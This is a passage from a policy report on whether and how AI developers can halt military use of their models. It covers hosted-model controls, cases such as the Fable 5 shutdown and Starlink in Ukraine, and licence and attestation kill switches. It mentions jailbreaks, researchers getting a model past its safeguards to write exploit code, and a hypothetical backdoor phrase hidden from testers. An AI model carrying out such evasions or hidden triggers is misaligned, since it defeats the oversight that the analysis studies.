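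Speed is the main military argument against these demands. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, especially in a massed attack. Suppose 60 drones reach a ship's defences over two minutes and an operator needs 13 seconds to review each one, as in the earlier air-defence example. One operator could review only nine, so most of the drones would get through under a rule of prior approval. Reviewing all 60 would take seven operators working in parallel. An enemy who jams the radio link can also disable any weapon that needs remote permission to fire.

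Most proposals for human control allow for this case. An officer can authorise the defence against the whole raid in a single decision, set its area and duration, and restrict it to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's rules would allow that, and the US directive already treats supervised defence against saturation attacks as a special category. The speed argument therefore does little to justify autonomous attacks on people in a city, where a few minutes' delay rarely leaves the attacker defenceless. Even in air defence, the loss of the Tornado shows how dangerous quick engagement can be when friendly aircraft are nearby. Jamming is a harder problem, because an attacking drone that loses its link must either abandon its attack or continue without human control. A treaty that required it to abandon the attack would create a real military disadvantage, and the treaty's supporters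 should admit that.

Human control is also hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can quickly remove the approval step. Inspectors would need access to code that states and companies want to keep secret. Turkey put on record that it did not read the group's report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

Rules can still be useful when inspectors cannot verify them. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and armies have not fielded such weapons on any scale. That may be partly because blinding lasers had limited military value, whereas autonomy has a great deal. Breaches of some of the proposed limits would also leave evidence. Investigators can often establish what a weapon hit, where it was and how long it had been flying, even if they never learn whether someone pressed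 a button.

### What the texts ask of developers

None of these proposals gives a weapon's developer a right to halt it. Only one exchange in the final session dealt directly with a developer's authority over a weapon in use, and in it Belgium sought to limit that authority. The draft let a weapon change its mission substantially if "a human" authorised the change. Belgium worried that this human could be someone working for the manufacturer, and asked for the words "a human operating the system". Its concern was about a company employee approving a change rather than stopping a weapon, but the request shows that Belgium wanted the system's operator to have authority over a live operation.

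Developers matter more in the stages before use. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in design and development. It also said states should test weapons in realistic simulations, review their legality before deployment and after major modifications, reduce bias in data, guard against automation bias and provide interfaces that people can understand. A manufacturer would do much of this work, but the draft placed the duties on governments. Its provision for states to share their experience of legal reviews even allowed for commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

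The removal of "design and development" from the September report is odd. Israel, Canada and others had argued that people can exercise control indirectly or in advance, and Israel named system design as one way to do so. The more a government relies on such control, the more it depends on decisions by engineers, whose work the report no longer mentions. The US directive is stricter on this point because it requires realistic testing, although Pentagon officials judge the results.

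Legal review is the most likely way these rules could reach an AI company. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants the draft's testing and review requirements to be as binding as the weapons reviews that the First Additional Protocol already requires. EJIL: Talk! notes that the adopted definition covers components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". An analytical engine that turns sensor data into an input for an autonomous weapon might therefore count as part of the weapon and need a legal review, even if it was not built for war.

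On that reading, a language model could fall within the definition if its output fed an autonomous weapon, although one that only summarised reports for an analyst probably would not. The reviewers would need to know how often the model makes mistakes, under what conditions, and what changes with each update. Much of that information belongs to the developer, so a government would have to ask for it in the contract.

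## Halting a service that the supplier runs

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can stop it, because every request passes through those servers. The developer has this power even though none of the rules that states discussed in Geneva would grant it.

Suppose a defence ministry's analysts use a hosted model to sort intelligence reports. Each question goes through five steps, usually within seconds:

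1. The ministry's software sends the question together with a key, a long secret code that identifies the customer.
2. The supplier's servers check that the key is valid and the account is active.
3. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for forbidden requests, reads the question.
4. The servers pass the question to the model the analyst chose, and the model writes an answer.
5. A classifier reads the answer, and the servers send it back.

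The supplier can break this sequence at several points, and its choice determines how fast the halt takes effect and who else loses service.

### Keys and accounts

A supplier can stop the next request that uses a key by revoking the key and closing any open sessions. Revoking a key affects everyone who shares it. If each analyst has a separate key, the supplier can cut off one person. If an integrator uses a single key for all its customers, the supplier cannot cut off the ministry without also cutting off, for example, a disaster relief agency. The supplier can do this without reading any questions, but it needs to know which key the offender uses.

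Suspending an account disables all its keys, and often its stored files and other services. The suspension takes effect within minutes, but few companies would suspend a government's account before their lawyers had reviewed the evidence. A cloud company can limit the damage by suspending one subscription, the unit in which it sells and bills services, while the customer's other subscriptions keep running.

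Neither measure takes back an answer that the ministry already has, and either can interrupt a longer task halfway through.

### Withdrawing a model

The supplier can also withdraw a model from everyone. It doesn't need to know anything about the users, so this is the easiest halt to carry out in a hurry, but the least precise. Withdrawal may take minutes or hours, because a model often runs in several data centres and other cloud companies may also sell access to it. The supplier's other models keep working, but a customer's software may still fail if its programmers named the withdrawn model and provided no alternative.

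### Classifiers and weaker models

A classifier can stop one request and leave everything else running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company uses classifiers to keep Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, from helping with cyberattacks. The classifiers check the conversation as it happens and stop the model from responding if the request or the answer looks dangerous. Like the refusals a developer trains into the model, they can stop a forbidden answer before it reaches the customer, even if the supplier has no reason to suspect that customer.

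To screen use of the service automatically, the supplier's software has to read everything. For Fable 5, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry might accept automatic screening of its classified questions but refuse to let a company store them for a month.

Classifiers miss some forbidden requests and block some legitimate ones. Users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. When forbidden requests are rare, this caution can block far more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose the ministry sends 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 99% of the forbidden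 requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block about 20 forbidden requests and 1,000 legitimate ones.

A classifier also has no information beyond the text. A request to summarise a phone log looks much the same whether the phone belongs to a foreign officer or an American citizen, although the supplier may allow one and forbid the other.

The supplier can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Switching models makes sense if the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. If the use itself is forbidden, as with mass surveillance, the weaker model will still do the forbidden work, but less well. Telling the user is important because an analyst who doesn't know about the switch may trust the weaker model's answer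 too much.

| Control | How fast it acts | Whom it affects | What the supplier must know | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | At the next request, or when open sessions end | Everyone who uses the key | Which key the offender uses | Permitted work that relies on the same key |
| Suspend an account or subscription | Minutes, after a decision that may take weeks | One customer, or one part of it | Whose account it is, with some evidence of misuse | The customer's permitted work, and perhaps access to its files |
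| Withdraw a model | Minutes to hours | Every user of the model | Nothing about the users | Every permitted use of that model |
| Block with a classifier | Before the answer arrives | Whoever sends a suspicious request | The text of requests and answers | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Send to a weaker model | Before the answer arrives | Whoever sends a suspicious request | The text of requests and answers | Nothing, but the answers may be worse |

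### OpenAI's deployment at the Pentagon

OpenAI reached a deal with the Department of War for classified work on 27 February 2026, the same day that President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company relies on three safeguards to enforce them, besides the contract and existing law:

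- **Cloud only.** The model runs in data centres. OpenAI does not install it on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one on board a drone.
- **Its own safety stack.** OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers and other protective software around the model, and says it has full discretion over them.
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

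The classifiers could give OpenAI the most control. The company says they help it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, but that doesn't necessarily mean they block requests. A classifier that blocks requests gives OpenAI a veto over every kind of misuse the classifier can recognise, while one that only flags them gives OpenAI supervisory control at most.

The researchers "in the loop" are like supervisors who might notice a pattern of misuse over several days. OpenAI does not claim that they approve each request.

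OpenAI's power to halt the model also depends on who operates the cloud. A classified cloud is closed to the public internet, and a company other than OpenAI may run it. If OpenAI's staff need permission from that company or the department to reach the servers, OpenAI can halt the model only while it has that permission.

A model hosted in the cloud could still power a fully autonomous weapon, although OpenAI argues that it cannot because such a weapon would require running the model on an edge device. A drone with a data link could send pictures to a distant model and receive a target in return. The link would cause delays and an enemy could jam it, so the design would work poorly in most combat. Cloud deployment also does not limit decision support, since a hosted model could suggest hundreds of targets to Maven's users without running on a weapon.

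According to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A classifier tuned to block fewer legitimate requests will usually miss more forbidden ones. OpenAI may insist on a strict setting, but Maven now has models from several companies, so a request that one supplier blocks could go to another.

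### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest known halt of a hosted model affected ordinary customers rather than an army. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a US government order. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published that day, says the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

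Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by the next day it had disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept working, and customers could switch to those or to a competitor.

The government's order targeted foreigners, whom Anthropic could not distinguish from its other users. A company that had already verified its users' nationality could have cut off only the foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to consider whether they need such checks. These checks would make a future halt more precise, but every user would have to give the supplier more personal information.

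The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, every model could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services around the world on 1 July, with access through other companies' clouds to follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable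 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. This much narrower control replaced cutting everyone off. The classifier took about two weeks to train and test, whereas the cutoff had taken less than a day.

Anthropic operated the mechanism for shutting down Fable 5, but the government decided when to use it. The company was technically able to restore the service at any time, but had no right to restore it for foreigners until the government agreed. Anthropic chose to include Americans in the shutdown because it could not tell them apart from other users.

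The Department of War took about seven months to remove Claude from its own systems, largely because it wanted replacements in place first. Fable 5's users had no transition period. A military that depended on a hosted model could lose it just as abruptly unless it had arranged an alternative.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft chose to cut off a military customer in 2025, but by then the customer had already moved its data elsewhere.

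In May 2025, Microsoft announced that reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on clouds that other companies supported.

On 6 August, a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a follow-up Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, describes an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands. The project grew out of a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander, so Microsoft presumably knew it was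 hosting intelligence material, though not necessarily what the material contained.

Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and internal messages, rather than the unit's files, because the company had promised customers privacy. They found evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

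Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take a little over a week. Microsoft announced a halt about seven weeks after the article. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, relays Israeli military officials' claim that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that its operations were not harmed. The officials had a reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes their claim plausible.

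Microsoft could have frozen the storage on the day the article appeared, but that would have locked a government out of its own data on the basis of a newspaper report, and perhaps disrupted lawful intelligence work.

The halt covered only some services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and the campaign group Access Now complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. The investigators' factual findings did not change. Microsoft is now strengthening its human rights reviews before it signs national security contracts, when it can still refuse without interrupting a service. It has also given employees an anonymous way to report suspected misuse of its technology.

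In this case the firm could halt the service because it controlled the servers, and its terms gave it the right to act because they prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. But it did not know in time what the customer was doing.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, carries data rather than running an AI model. Armies depend on it much as they depend on a model that the supplier runs, because it works only while SpaceX keeps providing it. Ukraine uses it to connect troops, aim artillery and control drones.

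In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, the Crimean port where much of Russia's fleet was anchored. Fortune (2023) quotes his explanation that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He was declining to start a service, which is different from stopping one that troops already relied on.

Later that month, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to three people familiar with the order who spoke to Reuters (2025). According to the report, staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. One witness remembered the outage lasting several hours,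 while another remembered several days. Ukraine later recaptured the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

The troops could not tell whether the cause was a fault, an attack or a deliberate cut. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon, which could explain little. The people who described the order believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a concern that some senior US officials shared. Even so, Reuters found no evidence that the US government had ordered the cut, and the account suggests that Musk controlled whether the service ran.

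In February 2026, SpaceX used similar controls against Russian troops using smuggled Starlink terminals. A blanket shutdown was impossible because Ukrainian forces also used Starlink (The Washington Times, 2026). SpaceX could see where the terminals were, according to an internet engineer in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), but it could not tell from a location near the front which army was using one.

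SpaceX first stopped Starlink terminals from working above a certain speed. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the limit at about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing strike drones. Ukraine then supplied a "white list" of its own terminals, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute. Both sides described severe disruption to Russian communications. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connections because they had not yet registered and the list was updating only once a day.

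SpaceX controlled the network, but it needed Ukraine's help to identify which users to cut off. An AI supplier could face the same problem if stolen keys gave an enemy access to its model. Only the customer would know which keys belonged to its own people.

The speed limits returned in October, and this time they hurt Ukraine. On 14 October its military command reported that drones were losing connection above 160 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Averre writes in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (2026) that the restrictions made some of Ukraine's most effective interceptor drones practically useless. Stationary or slow-moving terminals would not have reached the limit, so most users could stay online while some of the most urgent missions failed.

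It is less clear who decided this time. Meduza cites Western media whose sources said the Trump administration was behind the limits, though nobody has established how the White House made its decisions. Axe (2026) says in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* that Musk lifted the limits after a backlash and reimposed them in November, while the US government was pressing Ukraine to give up territory. If these accounts are right, the firm carried out the state's decision.

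Ukraine had no equivalent network to switch to. A Ukrainian company and a Danish partner announced on 27 October that they had tested the first satellite of a planned national network. A SpaceX rocket had carried the satellite into orbit. Axe also quotes a report that Ukraine had adopted an Israeli satellite system for drones that attack Russian oil refineries. Neither system yet matches Starlink, which has more than 10,000 satellites.

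### Maxar's satellite images

In March 2025, Ukraine lost access to satellite images that the US company Maxar supplied through a US government programme, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). Ukraine did not buy these images itself, but Ukrainians had accounts in the programme. Arab News carried a Reuters report that Maxar had disabled their access because the US government had decided to suspend those accounts. Two days earlier, the director of the CIA had said that Washington was suspending intelligence sharing with Ukraine, a step that put pressure on Kyiv to join peace talks.

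The message Ukrainian users received did not make this clear. It cited "an administrative request" and told them to reset their passwords to regain access, according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*. Someone planning an operation could have wasted time following that advice.

Maxar (2025) said that Ukraine was not a direct customer and that service to its own customers had not changed. The company operated the accounts, but the US government had bought the service and decided who could use it. The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* reported that access had returned by 12 March, a day after US and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah.

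Ukraine could keep using any images it had already downloaded, although they became less useful as troops moved. Maxar also said that each customer decides how to share its data, so another government with its own contract might have been able to help. An army that used a language model through an ally's account would be in a similar position, because the ally could cut it off without the developer deciding anything.

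### Who held the switch

| Case | Who decided | What stopped | What the user could do next | Effective switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government, though Anthropic extended the halt to Americans | Both models, for all customers | Use another model | The state |
| Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft | Some cloud storage and AI services | Move to another cloud, which it had apparently begun to do | The firm |
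| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | At least 100 terminals | Wait, or use other radios | The firm |
| Starlink for Russian troops, February 2026 | SpaceX, working with Ukraine | Unregistered terminals | Improvise with slower links | The firm, with a list from a state |
| Starlink for Ukrainian drones, October 2026 | Reportedly the Trump administration | Connections above a set speed | Fly slower or look for another network | Unclear, probably the state |
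| Maxar images, March 2025 | The US government | Ukrainian accounts in one programme | Use old images or ask other allies | The state |

A government can make use of a domestic firm's technical control over its service. Anthropic, Microsoft, SpaceX and Maxar are all American companies, so a foreign military that relies on one of them has to consider what both the company and the US government might do. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that the limits on Starlink have led other militaries to look for alternatives. The US military faces much less risk of a US government order to halt a service, because the government giving the order would also be the customer.

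The harm from a halt depends heavily on what can replace the service. A rival could supply the other data centre that Unit 8200 apparently needed, but nobody else could provide the thousands of satellites that Ukraine needed at short notice. Language models fall in between, because several companies sell capable ones but a military cannot put a new model on its networks quickly. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT that the US military began using for unclassified work on 31 August 2026 first went through months of security testing.

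Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime a country wants duplicated systems, "so that if one fails, you can still use the other." For a hosted model, that means approving and testing a second supplier's model while the first still works. It also means keeping copies of important files outside the first supplier's cloud, because suspending an account can cut off access to them too.

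## Halting a model delivered to a closed military network

A developer that delivers a model's weights gives up the controls it has over a hosted model. The customer's requests never reach the developer's computers, so the developer can't halt the model by revoking a key, suspending an account or switching off a server. It keeps little control over the delivered model. In the case of Claude Gov, Anthropic and the Department of War argued in court over what the company could still do to the model.

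### What Anthropic could not do to Claude Gov

The department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands each model to the department or to a main contractor, then only responds to feedback and requests. It cannot see the department's prompts or the monitor's risk scores, and cannot alter the model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated as undisputed that a deployed model is static, and that the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it for real work.

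In his March 2026 memo, Emil Michael warned that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model does not learn from the prompts it receives. Its weights stay the same, and Anthropic cannot patch them as a software company patches a program. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department decides when to install it. The model's answers can still change if the integrator rewrites the standing instructions that accompany each prompt or connects the model to new documents, but Anthropic controls neither.

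Evaluators test the model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with baseline results and with what people would say. Such tests could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. For example, a developer could in principle train a model to stop answering whenever it reads a certain phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase would be unlikely to discover this behaviour. This kill switch would be awkward to use, since somebody would still have to get the phrase into a document on the closed network. The government produced no evidence of anything like this in Claude Gov, and it conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

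Much of this technical account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who had an obvious interest in it. But the government did not rebut him, and it relied on his description of the testing in its arguments. Anthropic also told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts anyway, according to a Reuters report in Federal Times.

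### Refusals, successors and support

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they still work on a closed network. But the developer cannot tighten them after a scandal or relax them when they interfere with legitimate work. When the commercial Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control's prompts in 2025, Anthropic and its partners could fix the problem. A model delivered to a closed network might keep the same fault until a replacement arrived.

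The customer can also get around a trained refusal. It can find the refusal in testing and reject the model, or send the request to another company's model. If it has the weights in usable form, it can retrain the model to refuse less, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

The developer can also withhold its next model. The current one will stay as capable as it is today, but the customer will fall behind anyone with a newer model. Michael told reporters in September that the department wanted several suppliers because the leader in AI changes every month, "maybe every week", Vincent reported. Having several suppliers also makes withholding a model less effective, because the department can get its next one from a competitor.

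Finally, the developer can withdraw its engineers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted another supplier. President Trump's order of 27 February demanded such help and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was uncooperative during the phase-out. The effect of withdrawing the engineers was therefore never tested. Claude would have kept running, but any fault that the integrator's staff could not work around would have remained.

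### The F-35 as a slow switch

The F-35, a US-built fighter aircraft, shows how much power a supplier can have over equipment it has delivered. When the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could remotely disable European F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch.

An F-35 does not need a connection to the United States to take off. To remain useful for long, it needs two things that most buyers cannot produce alone:

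- **Updates.** The aircraft's computer identifies enemy radars by comparing their signals with a library of data files, and specialists in the United States prepare those files for most buyers. With an old library the aircraft still flies, but it may not recognise a radar that the enemy has since modified.
- **Spares.** Buyers draw most parts from a shared international pool. In 2023, US government auditors found that American F-35s were fit to fly a mission only about 55% of the time, with more than 10,000 components waiting for repair. If parts are that scarce for the country that runs the programme, a country without access to the pool would soon have to ground aircraft.

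A cut in support would take weeks or months to have much effect, so it could not stop a particular strike, and it would give the buyer time to adapt. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut off parts in 1979, by stripping other aircraft, smuggling components and making its own. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to maintain its F-35s at home and install its own software. The United States has the most control before delivery. When it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, it kept the jets that Turkey had ordered.

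A delivered language model needs less support than an F-35. Its weights do not wear out, and other companies supply the servers and their spare parts. The closest equivalent to the fighter's radar library is the model's knowledge of the world, which goes out of date after training, though analysts can partly make up for that by giving it recent documents. Ending support is therefore a slower and weaker way to halt a model than to halt an F-35, and a developer that wants a stronger one would have to build it into the product.

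### Licences that run out

The developer could build in an expiry date. An "off" signal may never reach a computer on a closed network, so most designs make the system stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a version for the chips that run AI models. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, each control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Renewal works as follows:

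1. A security block generates a long random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
5. The chip's work uses up the allowance. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

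Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the transistors on a chip that has 80 billion.

Today's military servers do not contain such chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread adoption another four years, or five and a half to eight years in total. The lock would also stop everything on the chip, including other companies' models. Petrie suggests regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers, and does not discuss giving the role to a model's developer.

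A developer could already put a similar check in the software that loads its model. But a customer that holds readable weights can load them with different software that lacks the check. To make the licence hard to avoid, the developer has to keep the weights unreadable outside approved software.

### Weights that open only on approved machines

Some processors can set aside a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read. Nvidia's recent AI chips support this. The developer would deliver the weights in encrypted form and keep the decryption key away from the customer's administrators. The key reaches the model through remote attestation, a procedure by which a machine proves what software it is running:

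1. The server starts inside the sealed area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the software there.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key into the sealed area, where the server unlocks the weights.

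Sealing slows a model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 7% drop in the amount of text a system could process. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of under 7% for a small model and almost none for one about nine times larger. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using such hardware to tie licensed weights to a single device, and presents that use as new.

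The same technology could let a defense ministry worried about tampering confirm that the model in service is the one it tested. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server also computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the signed report. The server's code is public, so an outsider can check that the fingerprint is correct without seeing the weights.

With attestation, refusing the key prevents a model from starting, but a server that has already unlocked the weights can keep running the model until someone restarts the server. The approved software therefore also needs an expiry date, after which it erases the weights from memory.

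The sealed area is also designed mainly to resist software attacks, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A military that has the machine in its own building can attack the hardware directly. With enough time and expertise it might succeed, though many customers would hesitate to break a lock they had agreed to in a contract.

If the key service runs inside the closed network, the military operates it and can keep approving its own servers. If it runs at the developer, each request and reply has to cross the gap between the networks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes expiring licences as a "pause button" for governments and allows for their delivery on physical media. In practice, a courier might carry a memory stick into a secure room every few days.

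### A 72-hour licence

Suppose a developer and a ministry agree on a licence that lasts 72 hours. At any moment,

*time until the model stops = 72 hours − time since the last renewal*

The formula is the same whether the developer has refused to renew or the unit has lost contact, because the server can't tell the difference. All it registers is that no licence has arrived. Take a field headquarters that renews at 08:00 on Monday:

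| What happens | When | When the model stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides to halt the model | Monday, 09:00 | Thursday, 08:00 | 71 hours |
| The developer decides to halt the model | Thursday, 07:00 | Thursday, 08:00 | 1 hour |
| The unit loses its communications | Tuesday, 20:00 | Thursday, 08:00 | 36 hours |

A halt can therefore take up to 72 hours. At the average pace of the US campaign against Iran, about 13,000 targets in 38 days, a military could carry out more than 1,000 strikes in that time. A shorter licence would make the halt faster but give units less time to restore communications. With a one-hour licence, any interruption longer than an hour stops the model. A submarine that stays silent for three weeks would need a licence of at least three weeks, and the developer would have to accept that a halt could take that long.

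Renewing early gives the unit more licensed time in reserve but delays any halt by the developer. If the headquarters renews every 24 hours and each licence lasts 72, the unit always has at least 48 hours left on its licence, so a halt takes between 48 and 72 hours.

Frequent renewals also create more chances for a server to shut down by accident. A server that renews every 72 hours does so about 122 times a year. If one in every 1,000 renewals failed, 500 servers would have about 61 unintended shutdowns a year, unless staff left time to retry.

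The allowance in Petrie's chips also resets to zero whenever they lose power. A field server that restarts after a generator failure would need a new licence immediately, even if it had just renewed its old one. Power failures could be far more common in the field than in a data centre.

Designers can soften the trade-off by having the server check in every hour, stop at once if it receives a signed refusal, and keep running for 72 hours if it receives no reply. This allows a fast halt for units that are in contact and lets the others keep using the model through a short outage. But a ministry that wanted to ignore a refusal could unplug the cable and carry on for up to 72 hours, so the developer cannot count on a faster halt if the customer is unwilling.

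### If an enemy captures the switch

An enemy could stop a model that depends on licence renewals without the developer's secret key, by jamming the link or bombing the building that issues the licences. Petrie proposes making licences last for days and preparing other routes for renewals, such as satellite links and couriers.

Attacks on the key could have longer-lasting effects. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could renew its licence, and all of them would stop for good. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the switch. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign.

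Allowing a licence to be renewed without every keyholder's signature protects the military if a key is lost, but it can also remove the developer's veto. Suppose the developer, the ministry and a neutral body each hold a key, and any two can renew the licence. Renewal is still possible if one key is lost, but the ministry and the neutral body can also keep the model running against the developer's wishes. If all three must sign, the developer can halt the model by refusing, but an enemy can also halt it by disabling any one of the three.

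A military might want expiring licences for its own reasons, because they limit an enemy's use of a captured model. If an enemy overran the field headquarters and took the server, it could use the model for at most 72 hours. With Petrie's chips, it could not use the model at all after unplugging the machine. A military could get this protection by issuing the licences itself, without involving the developer.

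### Failing stopped or failing running

A developer can design a system to stop working when its permission expires, or to keep running until it receives a valid order to stop. On a closed network, the developer can't rely on a stop order, because the customer can keep the system running just by blocking it.

When a model's licence expires, whether stopping or continuing is safer for the people affected depends on what the model is doing. If it helps a hospital ship order blood and antibiotics, continuing is probably safer. If it directs armed drones that have lost contact with their commander, stopping is probably safer, provided the drones have somewhere to go. In air defence, neither choice is safe in every situation.

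A ministry could avoid a single choice for everything by running separate copies for separate tasks, so that on failure the targeting copy stops and the supply copy keeps running. It would have to prevent staff from taking targeting questions to the supply copy. Failure could also be partial. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences whose expiry either shuts a chip down or reduces its capacity. A slower model might still serve a few urgent users, but it would not prevent a forbidden use, which may need only one answer.

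The ministry could also ask for an emergency override, such as a sealed code that gives a commander another 72 hours of use and leaves a permanent record. The developer would then have supervisory control at best. It could interrupt the model, but a commander could resume using it, and the developer would find out only if the record left the closed network. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI treaties should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. An override with a reliable record would apply the same standard to a contract.

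### How long it took to remove Claude

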